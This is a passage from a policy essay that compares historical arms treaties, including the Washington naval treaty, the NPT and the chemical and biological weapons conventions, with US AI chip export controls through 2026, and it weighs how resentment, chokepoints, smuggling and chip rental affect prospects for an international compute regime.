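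On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Ambassador Saito's note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, cited the treaty's withdrawal article and asked for a new agreement that would be "just, fair and adequate". A statement by Japan's Foreign Office, reported in Papers Past's *Full Security*, complained that the existing limits no longer gave Japan security and that its ratio was inferior. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1934), regretted the decision but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

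The limits stayed in force until the end of 1936. Some Japanese cruisers were heavier than the treaty allowed, but Japan largely kept to its smaller share of battleships until the treaty no longer bound it. The treaty failed much more because Japan left it than because Japan violated it.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids every member to develop, make or hold biological weapons. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty but secretly expanded its own germ-weapons programme soon after signing, eventually employing tens of thousands of people in it. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president,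 Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

The Soviet Union could not complain of unequal treatment under the Biological Weapons Convention. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Their account fits Kaplow's theory of mutual expectations better than any theory about fairness. Members of the convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

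The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. Members with stockpiles had to declare them and destroy them under inspection. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. Members can suspend a violator's rights or refer it to the Security Council.

Syria had long stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, pointing to Israel's nuclear weapons. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb. The government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them up. International investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The government denied it and accused the investigators of bias. Members suspended Syria's voting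 rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the Security Council.

Syria's complaint about Israel may help explain why it built the weapons, but not why the government used them on Syrian towns, which it did to win a civil war.

India's record is better evidence for equal rules. India refused to join the NPT, but it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared a stockpile and had destroyed it by 2009. However, chemical weapons were worth little to a country about to test nuclear ones, so India gave up much less than the NPT would have required.

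### Equality and compliance compared

Because members of the same treaty behave differently, the table sorts individual states under particular treaties.

| | Kept the rules | Broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Unequal rules** | Brazil under the NPT; Japan under the Washington treaty, largely, until it left | Germany under Versailles; Iraq under the NPT |
| **Equal rules** | India under the Chemical Weapons Convention | The Soviet Union under the Biological Weapons Convention; Syria under the Chemical Weapons Convention |

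Equality is neither necessary nor sufficient for compliance, because states have complied with some unequal treaties (top left cell) and violated some equal ones (bottom right cell). One clear case in each cell is enough to establish this, but so few cases can establish little else firmly.

These cases can't show that equality makes no difference. Even if equal rules made violations half as likely, the table would look the same. To estimate that effect, a researcher would need many treaties that differed in equality but were alike in the value of the weapon, the strength of inspection and the threats their members faced, and there have been too few arms treaties for this.

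Inspection doesn't reliably predict compliance either. Germany and Syria cheated under intrusive inspection, while Japan mostly complied without any. But the weapons also differed in how easily they could be hidden, and biological weapons are much easier to hide than battleships.

### When the restricted state is strong

The cases of Germany and Japan seem to support a narrower claim, that inequality is most dangerous when others impose it on a state strong enough to overturn it. After the First World War, the Allies used Versailles as the model for arms limits on Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria. In January 1928, Austrian customs officers at a station on the Hungarian border seized five wagonloads of machine-gun parts labelled as machine parts. The League's council expressed regret at how Hungary had handled the matter. Bulgaria's neighbours agreed to release it from its limits in 1938. Neither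 Hungary nor Bulgaria could upset the European order alone.

This comparison usefully holds the type of treaty roughly constant, but the claim is close to a truism because weak states can't overturn much. West Germany is a harder test. In 1954 it accepted special limits on the weapons it could produce, and an agency to check them, although it was becoming one of the strongest economies in Europe. Tanner dates the end of these controls to 1986. West Germany never repudiated them, probably because they came with permission to rearm, membership of an alliance and protection from the Soviet Union.

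Strength therefore matters less if the restricted state gets something it wants. Germany gained almost nothing by obeying Versailles, so M in the compliance inequality was close to zero. Japan's 1922 treaty spared it an arms race it could not afford. Japan had also negotiated and signed the terms itself, and it stayed in the treaty for 14 years.

Steven Ward, a political scientist, argues in *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017) that when established powers seem permanently unwilling to grant a rising state the standing it seeks, nationalists in that state gain an argument against any leader who cooperates with those powers. Moderates then change their minds, appease the hardliners or lose their jobs. Ward applies this argument to Germany and Japan between the wars, and contrasts them with the United States in the 1890s, which Britain accommodated peacefully.

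Japan's naval politics fit part of this account. Officers on the naval general staff resented the treaty from the start, and *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes their opposition as strong and growing through the 1920s. Their leader, Kato Kanji, believed Japan had a sovereign right to an equal fleet. Between 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced out the senior officers who had supported the treaties, and Japan then demanded parity.

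Oh's objection is about timing. The worst humiliations came in 1919, when the Paris peace conference rejected Japan's proposal for a clause on racial equality, and in 1924, when the United States banned Japanese immigration. Japan still stayed in the treaty. In June 1930 a crowd at Tokyo Station cheered the negotiators who had just signed another unequal naval treaty in London. Oh argues that the leaders' consensus collapsed only when the Depression discredited everything they stood for, including balanced budgets and cooperation with the West.

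German politics followed a similar course. The Nazis won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932. The Versailles limits were the same in both years, but by July 1932 about six million Germans were out of work. The grievance over Versailles cannot by itself explain the Nazis' gains, but in both countries a constant grievance probably gave radical parties a message that most voters already believed.

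Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, gives resentment a smaller role. He thinks leaving was strategically rational for the navy by the mid-1930s, and that Japan withdrew because weak civilian control let the navy's view prevail over diplomacy. When Japan's ambassador in London blamed the immigration law for Japan's hostility to the naval ratio, President Roosevelt called the explanation a smoke screen.

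Kanti Bajpai's review of Ward's book objects that Ward cannot say how much status mattered compared with security and economic aims (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues, 2019, *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table*). The objection applies to any argument based on these two countries. The two cases are also not independent, because the same world depression hit both countries and each saw the other defy the League and escape serious punishment.

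With that caution, the interwar record suggests asking whether AI chip controls are strengthening officials in Beijing who oppose any agreement with Washington, and whether those officials will be in charge when someone proposes one. This matters because China is strong enough to refuse a compute regime. Offering better terms later may not undo the damage. In London in 1930, Japan won a ratio of almost 70 per cent for smaller warships, but the treaty's opponents still attacked it. In the mid-1930s, an American dispatch from Japan, reproduced by ibiblio, warned that a senator's public suggestion of granting parity only encouraged the expansionists.

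## What the treaty offered that AI chip controls do not

Japan accepted an unequal naval treaty in 1922 partly because it got something in return. The US government writes its chip controls as rules for exporters, so they don't need the agreement of the countries they restrict. What those countries get in return has changed several times since 2022.

### Changes to the rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first broad restrictions on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A year later the bureau widened them to close loopholes and keep China from buying or making chips critical for military advantage, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced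 chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips almost freely. More than a hundred other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, would have faced import caps. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, would have received almost no chips.

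Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days before that, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that American companies and allied governments had protested against the rule.

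Policy towards China then loosened. In August 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell China a weakened chip called the H20 if it gave the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December he announced that he would allow the much faster H200 for a 25 per cent share. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into the regulations on 15 January. Officials now judge each application for such sales individually, where they used to presume a refusal. Among other conditions:

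- the seller may ship China and Macau no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States;
- no American customer may have to wait longer as a result;
- the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test the chips there first.

Few H200s seem to have reached China. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the licensed chips were still not moving. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence.

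### The rules in December 2026

Two more changes in 2026 tightened the controls. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences that some had thought were no longer necessary. The requirement covers any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China (Holland & Knight, 2026).

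The larger change, which took effect on 19 November, applies to rented chips. Chinese companies had been renting chips they could not buy, in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will rent a significant amount of computing power to these companies. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence if they want to keep serving Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant amount at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed adjusted for the precision of the arithmetic. That is roughly 760 H200 chips, at about 15,800 units each.

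The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the bureau thinks traders there are unusually likely to divert them. American companies operating in the five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The bureau threatens to impose import restrictions and further export bans on countries whose governments tolerate evasion. Brazil and Indonesia, both persistent critics of the NPT, now face a second set of unequal rules.

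### The reasons officials gave

Officials have justified every version of the controls on grounds of national security, but they have meant two different things by that. One is preventing misuse. The November rule's examples are weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". China's government could regard some of these as shared dangers, since a biological weapon designed with AI could kill people in any country. But the rule sorts companies by where they are headquartered and does not limit what an American company may train.

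The other meaning is staying ahead. The January rule cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and its conditions are partly meant to keep the buyer's country from overtaking the United States in advanced computing.

Safety appeared most clearly in the abandoned diffusion rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes one of the rule's aims as giving access to countries and companies that accepted certain "safety and security mitigations". In practice, these were mostly protections against the theft of chips and models. The November rule's examples do not include loss of human control over AI. If Washington later tells other governments that limits on computing protect everyone, they can point to several years of official texts that gave a different reason.

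### The NPT and chip controls compared

Comparing a treaty with one country's export rules is a little unfair, because the nuclear supplier groups are closer counterparts to those rules and also promised buyers very little. The comparison is still useful because the treaty shows what an unequal regime can offer those it restricts.

| | What the NPT promised | What it delivered | What chip buyers get |
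|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint by the privileged | Good-faith negotiations on disarmament | About 12,000 warheads worldwide, down from about 70,000 in 1986, but no agreement to eliminate them | No limit on American companies |
| Access to peaceful technology | The "fullest possible exchange" | Reactors, fuel and IAEA help for many members, at the suppliers' discretion | Ordinary trade for many countries, licences for others, nothing better than the H200 for China |
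| Security guarantees | None in the text | Alliance protection for some members, and a pledge to Ukraine that Russia broke | None |
| Assurance about rivals | Other members also give up the bomb | Four more nuclear-armed states since 1968, and a few secret programmes | China's rivals see it held back, but China gets no assurance about the United States |
| Inspection by an international body | IAEA safeguards | Regular inspection in most members with nuclear plants, with serious gaps in Iraq and Iran | Checks by American officials, sellers and American laboratories |
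| A vote on extension | One vote after 25 years | Indefinite extension in 1995 | None, though anyone may comment on the November rule for 60 days |
| A review forum | A conference after five years, and later ones if a majority wanted them | Eleven conferences, the last three without an agreed document | Private talks with Washington |
| A right of exit | Withdrawal on three months' notice | One announced withdrawal, by North Korea | No membership to leave, though a buyer can look for other suppliers |

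The treaty contained no security guarantees, and its sponsors, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, tried to make up for this with separate statements. In June 1968 the UN Security Council welcomed their statements that they would seek immediate help for a treaty member threatened with nuclear weapons. In April 1995, weeks before the vote on extending the treaty, all five nuclear-weapon states made further statements on when they would not use nuclear weapons against members that had none. These assurances were much weaker than an alliance, and Indian leaders had not considered the 1968 ones a good enough reason to sign.

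Most obviously, the NPT contains a disarmament clause and the chip rules contain nothing like it. The clause probably mattered less to most governments than their speeches suggest. Japan and West Germany, for example, ratified the NPT once they had better inspection terms, without waiting for disarmament. Reliable access to chips might therefore matter more to a country such as Malaysia than American restraint in developing AI.

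China's position is different because its main rival in AI is the United States. A compute regime could give China meaningful assurance about that rival only by limiting American companies.

Article IV of the NPT is vague, but no single supplier can repeal it, whereas Washington can change its chip rules quickly. In one respect, this has left countries that dislike the chip rules better off than critics of the NPT. The Trump government dropped the diffusion rule four months after it appeared, following protests by allies and companies, while the treaty's text has not changed since 1968. But Washington can also bring rules back quickly. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and much of that industry is now affected by a rule that took effect three days after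 the bureau released it.

### First reactions in Southeast Asia

Malaysia's government has complied with the new rules while complaining about them. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to follow them and promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements. He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had illegally re-exported chips, adding, "We cannot simply accuse."

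Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament he had concerns about the restrictions. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but refused to apply it to companies from China or elsewhere. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. Italy's prime minister privately gave a similar reason for ratifying the NPT in 1975.

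Malaysia has also offered some help with enforcement by asking the United States for a list of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, so that it could stop the chips from being shipped to other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Singapore's government called Singapore a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026). Both governments want American investment and made these statements in the rule's first few weeks, so the statements are weak evidence of what either country would do in a later regime. They do suggest that being restricted has not made either government unwilling to cooperate.

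### How resentment could carry over to a safety regime

Governments might not believe that a later regime was about safety. The United States has given them reasons to doubt it by taking a share of the revenue from chips it had called a security risk, and by issuing the November rule on the day Trump left to meet President Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often announces technology threats or penalties before such meetings. The Liberian experiment on leaders who profited from punishing suggests that these reasons for doubt could matter.

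The reply is that a regime with a different purpose would have different rules. A ceiling that also stopped American companies from training larger models would require a large sacrifice from the United States, which would make its concern about safety easier to believe. Resentment has not prevented all agreement on AI. In September the Chinese and American governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect, and Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

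These agreements are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that chip controls make any cooperation on AI safety impossible. But they are shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because neither would require China or the United States to give up chips, stop training a model or admit an inspector. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

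Resentment could also mean that a government needs larger benefits to join. The compliance inequality, pS + M + L ≥ B, shows roughly how. For a government with B = 10, S = 12 and p = 0.6, the expected penalty is 7.2. It will comply for membership benefits of 2.8 if it has no view of the regime's legitimacy (L = 0), but it needs 3.8 if it resents the regime and L = −1. Somebody has to supply the extra 1, perhaps as chips, money or a larger share of permitted computing power.

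Supporters of chip controls can answer that the controls give Washington something to trade, because it could offer to lift them. This argument holds as long as the other country wants the chips. The small number of H200 orders suggests that China may already want them less than American officials expected, and each improvement in Chinese chips would make the offer less attractive. A government that has spent heavily on its own chip industry may also refuse to depend on American chips again, whatever the terms.

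Inspection may be the hardest thing to get. To enforce the November rule, American officials want to know who owns a data centre's customers and how much computing power they use. Inspectors for a safety regime would ask some of the same questions, and a government might suspect them of working for American export enforcement. That suspicion has a precedent in Iraq. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN's weapons inspections there to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. The inspectors had already left, and the UN replaced their agency later that year.

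An international agency with both Chinese and American inspectors could reduce this fear, particularly if it counted chips and measured training runs without learning what customers were doing. A joint agency helped Brazil and Argentina accept inspection, but neither had a rival trying to slow its nuclear industry at the time. An agency could keep its findings from American export officials, but convincing Beijing that it had done so would be difficult.

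### Different sponsors and shared fear

The United States need not be the one to propose a compute regime. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House in September 2026, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs. At least in public, China was asking for more safeguards than the United States, which restricts its access to chips.

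This weakens the argument that resentment is the main obstacle. If the United States refuses limits on its own companies, a compute regime will fail even if China does not resent the chip controls. Privileged members blocked agreement in the same way at several NPT review conferences. But Xi's appeal does not show that he would accept inspectors. A country that is behind in AI has an interest in slowing the leader, so American officials could doubt that China is motivated by safety as readily as Chinese officials doubt American motives.

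Shared fear might change opinion faster than any new sponsor could. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, while the American-led embargo on strategic exports to the Soviet bloc continued. A serious AI accident could have a similar effect if the American and Chinese governments both thought it could happen to them. If each blamed the other's systems, it might instead lead to tighter controls. Bessent already argues that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

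### Proposals for a bargain over compute

The diffusion rule contained a limited bargain. A country in the middle tier could have doubled its ceiling on chip imports by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. This would have given more than a hundred governments a known route to better access, and the current rules offer none. But the United States had set the tiers alone and promised no restraint of its own. Some of the protests came from governments placed in a lower tier than their neighbours, including some members of the European Union.

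Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a fuller bargain in "Chips for Peace", a July 2024 Lawfare essay named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member states would regulate their own development of the most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting these efforts. Export controls would remain, but they would protect rules that also bound the countries applying them. States that would otherwise miss out on AI would have a claim to some of its benefits.

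O'Keefe's plan would add restraint by privileged countries and access for others, both of which the current controls lack. It is weaker on consent, because the United States and its allies would lead it, and China would be deciding whether to join a group designed by governments that already deny it chips. The essay also sets out principles without quantities, which could lead to the same disputes as Article IV of the NPT.

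In 2025, Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, distinguished between sharing resources such as computing power, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the money that AI earns. Exported chips could be used to train a dangerous model, just as India used material spread by Atoms for Peace in its 1974 nuclear test. A supplier that instead offers access to a model running in its own data centre can cut off a customer that breaks the rules. But this makes the customer dependent on the supplier, which is what many governments dislike about the present controls. Sharing money carries less risk of misuse, but it may do less to satisfy a country that wants its own AI industry.

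In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement to prevent its early development. Aaron Scher and his colleagues proposed a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. That is about a twentieth of the estimated amount for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Parties would move their AI chips into monitored data centres, but anyone could keep using existing AI systems.

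The draft agreement offers excluded states a different bargain from O'Keefe's. Its main benefits are that the same ceiling binds the leading countries and that inspectors check their compliance. This would give China an assurance about its rival that chip controls do not. The agreement offers less new technology, and countries that refuse to join would still face restrictions on chips. In that respect it resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention more than the NPT.

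Equal limits would not remove every grievance. The United States would enter such an agreement with more advanced chips than China and more experience of training large models. India objected to the nuclear test ban on similar grounds. China might respond by asking for time to catch up, or for the export controls to end as soon as the ceiling took effect. American officials would find a catch-up period hard to accept, because it would allow the training the agreement was meant to stop. Lifting the export controls would be easier if every chip went to a monitored data centre, where inspectors could see how its owner used it.

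## Whether chip supply chokepoints make other countries' consent unnecessary

O'Keefe and Scher both try to win other governments' agreement to limits on computing. They could offer much less if the countries that supply AI chips could impose limits alone. A handful of companies in a few allied countries make the machines, processors and memory that every leading AI developer wants. The strong form of the argument is that a compute regime needs only those countries' governments, and that resentment elsewhere makes no difference.

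The argument depends on chokepoints, stages of a supply chain where so few firms or states operate that they can cut everyone else off.

### Who makes AI chips

Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Factories called foundries use them to make processors for designers such as Nvidia. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

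The foundry share in this table comes from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), and the memory shares come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated the output of AI chips, and its *Geopolitics of AI* gives the ownership figure. An H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

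| Stage | Main companies | Governments with most control |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML, the only seller | Netherlands, United States |
| Foundries | TSMC, 72.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% in the same quarter | South Korea, United States |
| AI chips | Nvidia, 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026; Huawei, 0.88 million | United States; China |
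| Ownership of AI computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% at the end of 2025 | United States |

TSMC's share covers chips of every kind, including those in phones and cars, and is probably higher for AI chips alone.

The claim about supply is largely true, but even the allied companies have supplied China, knowingly or not. A teardown of the best 2025 chip from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Chinese firms also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American export controls on that memory took effect in December 2024.

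### Which governments each task needs

A compute regime would have to do more than stop the sale of new chips.

| Task | Governments whose help it needs | What they can do if they object |
|---|---|---|
| Denying new chips | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands | Approve sales, or enforce the rules slowly |
| Locating chips already sold | Wherever the chips are now | Let owners move or disconnect them |
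| Inspecting data centres | The host country | Refuse entry |
| Stopping resale and remote rental | Countries with busy ports or large cloud industries | Accept false paperwork, or not ask who the customers are |
| Restraining a rival producer | China | Build more chips |

The strong claim holds only for the first row. Chips already sold matter because a dangerous training run may not need many of them. Scher's draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A thousand H100s would therefore reach the limit in 10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can already use about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including rented ones. Refusing to sell China more chips would not enforce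 the limit.

Engineers could estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. But this works only if the owner keeps the chip connected, and owners of chips already in use would also have to agree to install new software.

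Inspection would require the consent of relatively few foreign governments. By Epoch AI's count, about 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If they chose to, Congress and the president could pass a law opening most of the world's large data centres to inspectors.

### A batch of servers from Taiwan to Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 125 servers containing 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which it secretly intends for a Chinese customer. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 each, the chips are worth $40 million.

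1. In Taiwan, a foundry makes the processors and a factory builds the servers. Taiwanese officials can investigate an odd order or ignore it. In August 2026 prosecutors there charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over a scheme involving 130 B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).
2. In Washington, officials decide whether to license the sale. They can find out who really owns the buyer or accept its paperwork. In an earlier case, American prosecutors say, the supposed buyer was a property company that had never completed a property deal.
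3. At a Malaysian port, customs officers can record serial numbers or wave the crates through. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, as Fortune (2025) reported.
4. At the data centre, inspectors can count the servers if Malaysia lets them in.
5. The company can now ship the servers to China, which gives Malaysian customs officers another chance to stop them. Or it can keep them and rent them to the Chinese customer over the internet, so that nothing crosses a border.
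6. In China, officials have no reason to help, since Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States controls.

Counting servers is not always reliable. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes the indictment of people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker. In August 2025, the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. That December, shortly before a visit by American officials, a broker and others allegedly used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers.

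Rental is harder to detect. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre needs a licence to serve a Chinese company at roughly 220 B300 chips, or 28 servers, since each chip counts for about 54,000 units of processing performance. But someone still has to find out who the customer is and what it is doing. The rule exempts systems that recommend videos or products, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and a customer can switch the same chips from that work to training a language model. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) argued that Malaysia would probably have to expand its Strategic Trade Act, or write a new law, to police rented computing.

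Malaysia's government has a financial reason not to look closely. The country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Much of the demand is Chinese. DayOne, a Singaporean company expanding in Malaysia, earned 69 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, presumably ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026).

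Still, Washington can change companies' behaviour without their governments' agreement. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that, a week after the November rule took effect, rental prices for B300s had fallen and Asian data centres were looking for American customers. An operator that expects to need more Nvidia chips next year has a lot to lose by cheating. In the compliance inequality, a large S makes up for a weak L. This pressure works best on companies with a legitimate business to protect and worst on front companies set up for a single shipment.

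### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the computing power in China, but only about 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The range is so wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at around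 140,000 chips. Epoch AI's dealer calculation draws on that estimate, so the similar results for 2024 do not independently confirm each other.

Two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the defendants sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them when it checked, and the missing 50,000 may not all have gone to China.

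By contrast, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth only $13.4 million in total. A regime could therefore prevent a great deal of smuggling by watching a few very large importers, which requires help from a few host governments rather than all of them. Malaysia's government would be one of these. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but the gap here is large.

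American prosecutors have become more active:

- In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of Super Micro, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two colleagues. He has pleaded not guilty.
- That same month the FBI arrested three people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.
- On 1 October they had a California businessman arrested for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers (US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026)).
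- On 12 November a Taiwanese broker in the Super Micro case pleaded guilty to four counts and agreed to testify.

Taiwan's prosecution of its own residents in August shows how much a willing supplier state adds to the enforcement of chip controls. But 74 of the 130 servers in that case had allegedly reached China before anyone was charged, and the former head of Super Micro's Taiwanese business is still at large.

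Renting may give China more computing power than smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount rented at roughly 670,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents. Most of this was legal until November 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). A supplier can cut off a rented chip much more easily than a smuggled one, so the new rule could quickly reduce rentals if host countries help enforce it.

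### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their combined computing power will be less than 4 per cent of that of Nvidia's chips. The Hudson Institute cites another estimate, that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States.

Much of this output still depends on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, about 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made HBM alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

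However, a small share of a very large total is still a lot of chips. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 would exceed the median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China in the previous two years. No supplier state can stop China's government from using chips made in China, so any limit on training there needs Chinese consent.

### Why fixed capabilities escape first

Developers need less computing power each year to reach the same capability. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That figure measures the price of running models and reflects cheaper chips as well as better methods, so the number of chips needed to train a model probably falls more slowly. The table starts with a capability that needs 100,000 chips today and shows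 how that number changes if it falls 13-fold or threefold a year. The last column follows a leading developer whose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the computing power of newly sold chips has grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

| Years from now | Chips needed, 13-fold fall | Chips needed, threefold fall | Leading developer, in today's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
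| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 7,700 | 33,000 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 590 | 11,000 | 625,000 |
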